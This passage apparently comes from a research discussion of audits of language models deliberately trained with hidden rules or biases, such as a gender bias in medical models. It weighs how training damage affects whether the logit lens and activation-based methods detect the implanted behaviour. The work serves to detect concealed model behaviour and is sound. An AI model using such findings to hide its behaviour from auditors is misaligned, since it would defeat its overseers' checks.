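A method's failures in these audits may carry over to harder ones better than its successes do. Zhong and colleagues argue that a method that struggles with a simple rule over ten labelled fields is unlikely to solve a harder audit. But Wang and colleagues found that the training had damaged many of these models' ability to chat and reason normally. They retrained 80 of them by a gentler method, and the logit lens became more useful mainly for the models whose general abilities improved most, so part of its failure may be due to the damage. This is a correlation, and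 it was reversed among the medical models with the gender bias, where the activations of models that retained more of their chat quality revealed less about the bias.
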